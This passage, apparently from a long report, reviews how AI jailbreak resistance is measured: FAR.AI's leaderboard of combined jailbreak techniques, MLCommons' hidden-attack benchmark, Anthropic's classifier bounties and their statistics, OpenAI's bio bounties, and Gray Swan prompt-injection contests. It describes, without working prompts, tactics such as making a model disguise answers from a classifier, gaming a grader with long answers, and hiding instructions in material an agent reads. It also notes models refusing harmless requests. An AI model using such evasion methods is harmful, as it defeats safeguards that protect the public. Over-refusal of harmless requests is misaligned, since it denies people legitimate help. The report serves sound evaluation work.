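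*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a similar result for eight AI agents that operate phones. The agents' general performance had a correlation of 0.24 with choosing safely, but 0.91 with producing a relevant action at all. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both completed about 53% of ordinary tasks. When they did take a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

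Model capability can't explain a difference in results between two filters protecting the same model. Capability becomes a problem when a developer replaces the model and the filter together and credits the filter with the change.

Incompetence can also pass for safety. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, counts a failed attempt as safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest score of the 18 on a hard science test. Another benchmark, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. It scores models by F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

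F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

AgentHarm, R-Judge and a third benchmark, InjecAgent, also ranked the same 18 models differently. This doesn't make any of them wrong, because they test different behaviours, but it means that a developer's choice of benchmark partly determines which model comes first. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues' results for their first seven models seemed to show a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02.

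The choice of judge can matter even more. Most jailbreak tests use an automated judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two well-known judges graded the same 12 million answers from one small model. One counted 4.4% as successful attacks and the other 0.3%. Even among the few answers that the second judge flagged, the first also flagged fewer than half.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

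FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to build a test that is harder to memorise and puts a price on a break. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes a catalogue of 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled by hand.

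The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than half succeeded. It then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again requiring at least half to succeed, and finally on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

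Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, had 448 universal jailbreaks by this definition. Of these, 63 came from the random combinations and 385 from the expert's, which is more than three quarters of the combinations the expert wrote. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249, with 18 from the random combinations and 231 from the expert's. None of the 1,500 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The true counts are probably higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised but wrongly flagged only about 2% of the other answers.

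FAR.AI puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These are simple averages, the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, and may find that ten successes are really one trick with small variations. FAR.AI therefore also models an attacker who draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, gives the promising ones about a hundred attempts to make sure they are reliable, and stops at the first that passes. The expected bill is roughly

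cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

where the redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one combination in ten passes a quick check of eight attempts, and one in 50 passes the full test of 103. The attacker will try 50 combinations on average. Each takes eight attempts, and one in ten takes another 95, for an average of 17.5. Without redundancy, the total cost is 50 × 17.5 × $0.10, or about $88. If the attacker skipped the quick check and gave every combination 103 attempts, it would be $515. With FAR.AI's real data, the modelled cost in the median domain is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini.

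For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI can give only a lower limit on the cost of a break. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, since at that rate 1,000 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. An attacker would then need more than 300 combinations on average, which FAR.AI calculates would cost over $14,200.

That limit depends as much on how long FAR.AI searched as on the models. Random search also found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok or Gemini, so all four models get the same figure there, but this doesn't show that they are equally well protected. The prices also leave out the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI offers them as a relative comparison for attackers without its tools, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI varied the assumptions. An attacker with a better method than random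 search might pay far less than $14,200.

FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum for a similar reason. A model that fails it would have been safer with publicly documented defences already in use at other companies. A model that passes has resisted common attacks that don't adapt. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, because running them on thousands of combinations would cost too much. The test is therefore large but static, and the adaptive attacks on the 12 published defences show that a score of zero on a static test can guarantee little.

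The random search was a good guide to the domains in which the weaker models are most vulnerable. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the success rates of the random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. So a developer could use random search to find the domains that need work, and save the expert's time for models on which random search finds nothing.

The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as before, or more, and random search found more on it overall. FAR.AI gives no cause, but the pattern suggests that SpaceXAI strengthened a safeguard specific to biology, such as a classifier, and did little about the jailbreak techniques. That may have been a sensible priority, given how bad a biological attack could be, but a company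 that chose its safeguards mainly by tests in biology would probably get the same results. An average over the five domains would have hidden both the improvement in biology and the lack of improvement elsewhere.

### A benchmark with hidden attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes sending 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight models, and then sending the same requests disguised with known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

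The gap was widest in the two categories where the models had the lowest rates of unsafe answers to plain requests. Under attack, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. A developer who tested only plain requests would have thought these two categories needed the least attention.

MLCommons publishes its classification of jailbreaks, its scoring rules and its judge's error rates. It withholds the identity of the attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the record of which attack went with which request. It also withholds the models and instructions behind its automated judge, because a developer who knew them could tune a model to score well with the judge. MLCommons keeps the full evidence, including the models' answers and the human labels, for authorised auditors and researchers to inspect under controlled conditions.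 So far, the only outside check that Maple and colleagues mention is a review of the attack code by one of the consortium's member organisations.

Auditors could look for mistakes like one that MLCommons found and disclosed after running the test. A Qwen model wrote the prompts for one attack and was also among the eight models tested, which may have made it look weaker than it is. Readers would not be able to find this kind of mistake without seeing the attacks.

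The judge is a bigger worry. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled answers must have been much harder to judge than the typical answer in the test, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. MLCommons itself warns against treating the rates of unsafe answers as precise and relies more on relative grades, which would cancel any error that affected all models equally.

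Keeping its prompts secret also limits which models MLCommons can test. It chose only open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because a company that hosts its own model could keep the prompts it receives. Such companies' terms of service may also forbid attacks. As a result, the benchmark does not measure the safeguards around Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI instead attacked the companies' live services, which meant sending each company the attacks used in the test.

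### Whether developers can fit these tests too

One objection to both benchmarks is that developers will tune their safeguards to them, as with any other benchmark. FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources, and it shared an unredacted report with the developers so that they could improve their safeguards. A classifier could learn to recognise the 67 techniques, even though no developer can memorise all 100 million combinations. MLCommons hides its prompts, but a determined developer could build a fair imitation because the attacks came from existing work and the 264 requests came from a public set of about 12,000.

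A minimum standard is still useful when developers train specifically to pass it. A developer who trains against all 67 techniques only to pass the test still protects people from some real attacks, because amateurs are likely to use techniques that circulate online. FAR.AI encourages this training and recommends turning newly found jailbreaks into reusable templates for future tests.

But the more developers train on the catalogue, the weaker a score of zero is as evidence that a model resists attacks outside it. Training on known attacks cut the success rate of stored attacks on MetaSecAlign to 2%, but left it almost defenceless against the search. A developer could also teach a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless, and counting universal jailbreaks wouldn't penalise this. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer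 unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues list this kind of refusal as one possible explanation, along with models not understanding the disguise and errors by the judge.

Hiding the attacks slows this process, and so does publishing little detail about the results. MLCommons gives each model an overall grade and a resilience gap but no breakdown by attack or category, so developers have very little to tune against. It withholds the breakdown mainly because its error margins are too uncertain, and it plans to publish more detail once they improve. That detail would help developers find their models' weak spots, but it would also make it easier to tune models to the test.

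Another remedy is to keep changing the test. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks develop. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, turns the weaknesses it exposes into new test tasks. The first 50 such tasks succeeded on the first run between 36% and 82% of the time against nine other models. But recombining old techniques doesn't add a new kind of attack, so changing the test helps most when somebody contributes one. Changing the test also makes scores hard to compare over time. The resilience gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons test to 7.57, but MLCommons cautions against reading this as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

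A tester could check whether developers are tailoring their models to the published catalogue by keeping a few techniques out of it and out of every report to developers. If the next version of a model resists the listed techniques better but the hidden ones no better, its developer has probably tailored it to the list. The hidden techniques would have to start out about as hard to resist as the listed ones. Each would stay useful for only a few rounds of testing, especially if the tester has to send it to the developer's own servers.

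Adaptive tests can also mislead, since a defence tuned to beat one search program may still fail against a human attacker. Nasr and colleagues ask developers not to treat their attacks as a target for this reason. A catalogue of stored attacks also can't rank the models that pass it. FAR.AI's test clearly separates Grok and Gemini from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which of the last two is harder to break. That would take attackers who keep trying after the known techniques have failed.

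## Paid bounties: the record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to find universal jailbreaks since August 2024. When it launched its first bounty for them, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The target was Constitutional Classifiers, filters whose rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has since redesigned these filters several times and paid people to attack each new design, so there is now a record of what a developer can learn from bounties when choosing between designs.

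### Training classifiers on written rules

Training the classifiers starts with a constitution, Anthropic's term for a set of plain-English rules listing harmful and harmless content. The chemistry version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and high-school chemistry as harmless. For every entry, Anthropic generates requests and then answers, using a model it has trained to help but not to refuse. It has these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers are trained on the same content in many forms. It also adds ordinary requests written by contractors.

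In the original design, Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer, while the model is still writing it, and after every token it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the prediction passes a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. A stopped answer stays stopped, so what counts in practice is the highest score so far. The training gradually switches to that rule:

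pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's score after t tokens, pₜ is the prediction that training compares with the correct label, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token at a time.

### The first bounty

About 800 people applied to the first bounty. Anthropic had a Claude model score the applications for skill, effort and ethics, and invited 405 people. It counts 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received a description of the defences and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single method that got the model to answer all ten could earn up to $15,000, and methods that worked on fewer questions earned less.

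Anthropic estimates that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task. It divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent something. It set the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why the company usually says "over 3,000". The true figure may be lower if people overstated their hours.

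Anthropic graded each answer by comparing it with the answers of an unguarded model. Suppose the forbidden question was how to bake a sourdough loaf. The unguarded model answers it several times, and a language model turns the recurring details, such as the type of flour, the rising time and the oven temperature, into a marking list. A grader, also a language model, then gives the participant's answer a point for each listed detail. If the unguarded answers average eight points, the participant needs four to pass. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, and real attackers would rarely get such good feedback.

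Participants sent in 113 reports, of which Anthropic set aside 28 as inapplicable, off topic or superseded. None of the other 85 contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports. The company paid $95,000 in total.

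The result depends heavily on how hard the questions were. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question and only four included an answer to the hardest, so someone might well have won if all ten questions had been like the easiest.

The prototype's success against paid attackers also depends on how much it blocked, which was about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic's paper also describes a later version that raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but no participant had attacked it. The evidence for its strength was that it stopped more than 95% of machine-written jailbreaks in a static test. So the paper showed that one filter withstood paid attackers and that a different filter was practical to use. When Anthropic later paid people to attack a version that was fit for release, the attackers found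 four methods that got answers to every question.

One report seemed to show that the prototype had failed on all ten questions. Staff found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. A benchmark that only records a classifier's verdicts would have missed this bug. Anthropic now treats reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, because it has more than once seen bugs bypass its safeguards as effectively as jailbreaks.

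### How participants beat the grader

The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent and received general textbook material that shared details with the marking list. Others got the model to write at great length, so that the answer would include more of the listed details. In the sourdough example, a 5,000-word essay on baked goods might pass because it mentions flour, rising times and oven temperatures, even if it never explains how to make the loaf. When Anthropic staff read the high-scoring answers, they judged many of them far less useful than an unguarded model's.

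A separate experiment fits this account. Anthropic sent a random tenth of the participants' requests to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% got an answer that passed, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer matched the marking lists. The figure fell to about 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

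Participants supplied what the payment rule rewarded, which is a mild version of the cobra effect. The reports therefore overstate how much dangerous information participants got out, which is reassuring. But the 4,720 hours also overstate how much effort went into attacking the classifiers, because participants spent some of that time targeting the grader instead.

The rule also gave participants no reason to seek answers more than half as detailed as the unguarded model's. Anthropic acknowledges that they might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. It has since changed the rule so that participants get 5% more for each answer that reaches three quarters of the unguarded model's detail, and a larger share of the money goes to methods that work on every question.

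### The public demo

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demo in which anyone could try to jailbreak Constitutional Classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each with one question related to chemical weapons, and an automated grader gave immediate results. There was no prize at first, but two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counts 339 participants, all of whom passed the first level, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total and sent more than 300,000 messages.

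Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the final answer and make sizeable changes for some of the other questions. The other two participants used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which ran the bounty with Anthropic. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, although two had not qualified for the advertised prizes.

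According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), this took each of the four at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Even with a method that had worked on seven questions, everyone who passed the eighth spent at least three more hours on it.

The demo was easier to beat than a real product, partly because a grader checked answers for participants. Somebody building a weapon could only check an answer by following it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers on what those people had tried. But it warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy might be weaker than the demo's, because they were smaller and set to block fewer harmless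 requests.

On seven of the eight questions, the winners' answers averaged less than a point above the pass mark. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but admits that people moved on as soon as they had passed. The scores fit both explanations. On one question, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model's 4.4, so a jailbreak doesn't always make answers measurably less detailed.

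### Reusing what the participants found

Anthropic (2025) opened another bounty that May, with rewards of up to $25,000, to test new classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4. The programme became permanent when the model came out, and the top reward is now $35,000. Anthropic uses the results to help select its safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the bounty as "a regular signal for how well (or poorly) our classifiers are working". By the launch, the bounty and other red-teaming had uncovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic had found a fix for each.

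Eric Rescorla asked whether such repairs do much good in ordinary software, and Anthropic has some evidence on the question for classifiers. Staff sorted about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty by date, had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, so repairing old jailbreaks did block most of the newer ones. But many of the same people probably wrote both halves and kept using their favourite tricks, and a newcomer's attacks might have succeeded more often. The repair also increased the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

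Anthropic also turned the participants' attacks into a static test. The classifiers it planned to release with Claude Opus 4 blocked 98.3% of the attacks, and the prototype from the first bounty blocked 93.1%. The comparison is biased towards the newer classifiers because participants wrote the attacks to get past an early version of the system, so it is weak evidence about which would withstand direct attacks for longer.

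### Four designs and what they cost

In January 2026 Anthropic published bounty results comparing four designs. Its main measure is the number of high-risk attacks found per query that participants sent. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives on at least six of eight questions. Anthropic left out participants whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they may have been using the free access for something else.

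| Design | How it works | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two-stage | A small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
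| Production | A probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines their scores | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Attackers had found that they could get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. The exchange classifier was designed to fix this by reading the request and the answer together. It removed much of the weakness, but it required running a larger model over every answer, so the design used 50% more compute.

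The next two redesigns mainly aimed to reduce computation. In the two-stage design, the small classifier only selects conversations for a closer look, so its false alarms use some extra computation but don't cause refusals. This design needed less than a fifth as much computation as the previous one, and participants found flaws at the same rate. The production design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which takes almost no computation to run. For conversations that look suspicious, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month-long shadow deployment, it flagged about one request in 2,000.

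The bounty helped show why the previous generation needed replacing, and was later used to check that the designs needing less compute were no easier to break.

Anthropic made many smaller choices without a bounty. Staff designed the probe using about 7,000 stored attack conversations, written by people whose attacks had never gone into the training data. On these conversations, a probe reading every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes reading fewer layers missed more. In one experiment, staff chose the relative weights of a probe and a classifier by minimising missed attacks on the same conversations they used to report the result. Dwork and colleagues warned about reusing a holdout in this way. It probably did little harm here, because staff tuned only one number and equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination. Anthropic also warns that relying solely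 on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and says that regular attacks by people remain essential.

### How much of the difference could be luck

The production design's rate of finds is just over a quarter of the last generation's. But this compares 13 finds with one, and numbers this small vary a lot by chance.

Suppose that the two designs were equally easy to break. They had 14 finds between them in 893,000 queries, and the production design received 198,000 of those queries, or 22%. Each find would therefore have had a 22% chance of being against the production design. The chance that at most one of the 14 was is

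0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

If both designs had the same true rate of finds per query, a split at least as favourable to the production design as 13 to 1 would still happen about 15% of the time. The production design's one find in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million (95% confidence interval), a range that includes the previous generation's measured rate of 18.7.

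More attacks would have largely settled the matter. If the production design had also received 695,000 queries and participants had kept finding flaws at the same rate, they would have found three or four, compared with 13 in the other design. A gap that large would occur by chance between 1% and 2.5% of the time.

The designs faced different tests, although this calculation assumes they faced the same one. The last generation guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage design guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic argues, at least for the first change of model, that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. It also changed the rules before testing the two-stage design. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and marking lists for practice, raised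 the top reward to $35,000, reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, and stopped deducting credits for queries.

It is hard to tell which designs these changes favoured. More money and better practice material should lead to more finds, which would make the newer designs look worse than they are. But people may send more careless queries when queries are free, which lowers the number of finds per query without making the safeguard stronger. Smaller rewards for partial success may also have discouraged people from reporting some high-risk finds, such as attacks that answered six questions.

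Comparing only designs that Anthropic tested under the same rules avoids this problem, but leaves even fewer finds. If the last generation and the exchange classifier were equally weak, a split as favourable as 13 to 2 would still occur about 25% of the time. The equivalent figure for the two-stage and production designs is about 51%, so their results give no indication of which is stronger.

There is better evidence for reading the answer together with the request, which all three newer designs do. Participants made 8 finds in 993,000 queries against these designs combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous generation. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 4.5% of the time. The changed rules could also explain the difference. So could a single talented participant who reported several finds, because the calculation treats every find as independent.

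Anthropic also notes that the production design's only find took 30 hours, longer than the quickest find against any other design. This comparison is biased against designs with more finds, because the quickest of 13 finds will usually be faster than a single find, even if the average time is the same. The average time is a better guide, and for the two-stage design it was 33 hours.

The production design can still be a good choice, because it takes about a fortieth of the compute to run that the exchange classifier does, and that figure doesn't depend on luck. But the bounty results can't show that it is the hardest of the four designs to break, or even rule out that it is as weak as the last generation.

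### Breaks from outside the bounty

No participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage design to answer all eight questions. Anthropic reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it also broke Constitutional Classifiers after months of expert work, and that Anthropic confirmed the result would have met the bounty's definition of a universal jailbreak.

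Outside testers at FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4's new safeguards in a six-hour test, according to *Claude 4 You*, an essay published around the model's launch. The quickest winner of the demo needed 33 hours, but the two tests used different classifiers and may have set different standards for success.

The production design's clean record depends partly on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Anthropic announced that no red-teamer had yet discovered one against this design, meaning a jailbreak that gets the model to answer all eight questions. But a footnote in the accompanying paper defines universal jailbreaks as methods that work on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk attack found against the production design got answers to six or seven of the eight, so it would count under the footnote's definition. It would also reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold,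 though FAR.AI grades answers differently.

### What an unclaimed prize can prove

Hundreds of people tried to break Anthropic's classifiers in the first five days of the seven-day public demo, and nobody succeeded until the sixth day. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that everyone had failed, even though the classifiers would have been just as weak.

The other campaigns that ended without a winner could also have done so by chance. Participants in the demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype in the first bounty had been just as easy to break, 4,720 hours of attacks would have produced none about 28% of the time (e to the power of −4,720/3,700). The natural comparison for the production design is the previous generation, against which participants made 695,000 queries and found four attacks that answered all eight questions.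 At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the production design would have produced none about 32% of the time.

Even these figures give every hour of attack equal weight. The four winners of the demo spent about 200 hours in total, so the other 335 participants averaged little more than ten hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes at least 33 hours to find, a thousand people who each give up after ten will never find one, despite 10,000 hours of red-teaming. Participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours, also less than any winner of the demo needed. A developer would learn more about whether a skilled and patient attacker could succeed from a few experts with a month each.

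When each participant spends ten hours on a bounty, an unclaimed prize is fairly good evidence that a safeguard has no easy breaks, but poor evidence about breaks that would take an expert several weeks. Easy breaks matter because Anthropic says its main worry is a person with basic scientific training who finds a working jailbreak on the internet. Before the classifiers, such jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. If one of them had still worked, somebody would surely have collected the money for it. In the first bounty, none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that beat models without classifiers.

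How long a model takes to break is more informative than whether anyone broke it. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the AI Security Institute has broken every leading model it has tested, but that for some models the time it needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which a record of wins and losses would not show.

A prize may also go unclaimed because the best attackers didn't compete for it. Only a winner earns the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculates from a top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours' work, and almost nobody wins. On average, the demo paid roughly $15 an hour ($55,000 for about 3,700 hours), and the first bounty paid about $20. Professionals who expected to do no better than average could easily have earned more elsewhere. Schechter hoped an unclaimed reward would set a lower limit on the cost of a flaw, but at such low average pay it may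 not.

Unlike the software company in Ozment's story, Anthropic can check how many people are trying to earn the bounty, because it admits the participants and can see their queries. Anthropic has said it will track how many people are active and watch black markets for jailbreaks on sale. If too few people take part, or if jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty pays, it may raise the rewards or recruit more attackers.

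## Confidential bounties and open competitions

Anthropic has published enough about its bounties for outsiders to dispute its conclusions. OpenAI has offered similar rewards for biology jailbreaks since July 2025, but its announcements cover only the rules and prizes. Gray Swan, a security company, runs open competitions in which anyone can attack models from many companies, and it publishes detailed statistics on the results.

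### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI set ten questions about biology and chemistry and offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single prompt that got all ten answered from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts could earn $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success.

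| Announced | Target | Task for the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions, no moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | One prompt, five questions, no moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | One universal jailbreak of a preset biology challenge | $50,000 |

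OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition "without prompting moderation", which presumably means a winning prompt must also avoid triggering the company's other filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition and halved the number of questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

These changes make the rounds hard to compare. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. It has an 11% chance of working on all ten questions but a 33% chance of working on all five, so the same model would look much weaker on the shorter list. The five questions may also have been harder than the original ten. Fixing the questions in advance lets OpenAI hold every participant in a round to the same standard, but a safeguard could pass by being strict only on those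 few subjects.

OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and considers applications from others, who give their affiliation and experience. Everyone accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant who broke the safeguards couldn't say so publicly.

None of the four announcements gives the number of participants, the hours they spent, their best result or whether anybody won. OpenAI also doesn't attribute any change in its safeguards to a participant's finding. The only hint of the results is that OpenAI doubled the reward. It could have done so because nobody had claimed the smaller one, as in Ozment's scheme, because too few people applied, or because it considers a jailbreak of a newer model more dangerous.

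Some secrecy makes sense, since a working biology jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic published the hours, reports and payments from its first bounty, and none of those figures helps an attacker. OpenAI can still use its findings internally to choose safeguards, but outsiders can't treat the absence of a reported jailbreak as evidence that the safeguards work, because they wouldn't be told if someone found one.

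OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, but left jailbreaks out of scope and referred people interested in them to its private campaigns. The company doesn't want to pay for prompts that make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. The public programme does cover prompt injection attacks that work at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade account bans, and a stored set of prompts can't test whether those bans hold.

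### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios, each with an AI agent, simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one scenario, the agent works as a medical clerk and must not reveal other patients' records. Participants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. An AI system judged the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

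Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules about 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions. That rate was 27.1% when attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to misuse, where the attacker is the user.

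Some of the contest's 62,000 successful attacks may have exploited the same weaknesses, because Gray Swan based some prizes on the number of successful attacks, which gave participants good reason to reuse whatever worked. One reusable attack succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's o3 may also have looked weaker than it was because it was added late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models.

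A later contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every attack hid instructions in outside material, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer to the user also had to show no sign of the attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (roughly 60 successes) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (roughly 1,700). Chance can't explain a gap this large, though it could explain the difference between 13 finds and one in Anthropic's bounty.

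Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off the classifiers and other filters they normally run alongside their models. The results are therefore useful for comparing how well companies train their models to resist attacks, but not for choosing a classifier.

In both contests, attacks that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. In the later contest, the 44 stored attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the stored attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who can have people attack only one model would probably learn most from the most robust one.

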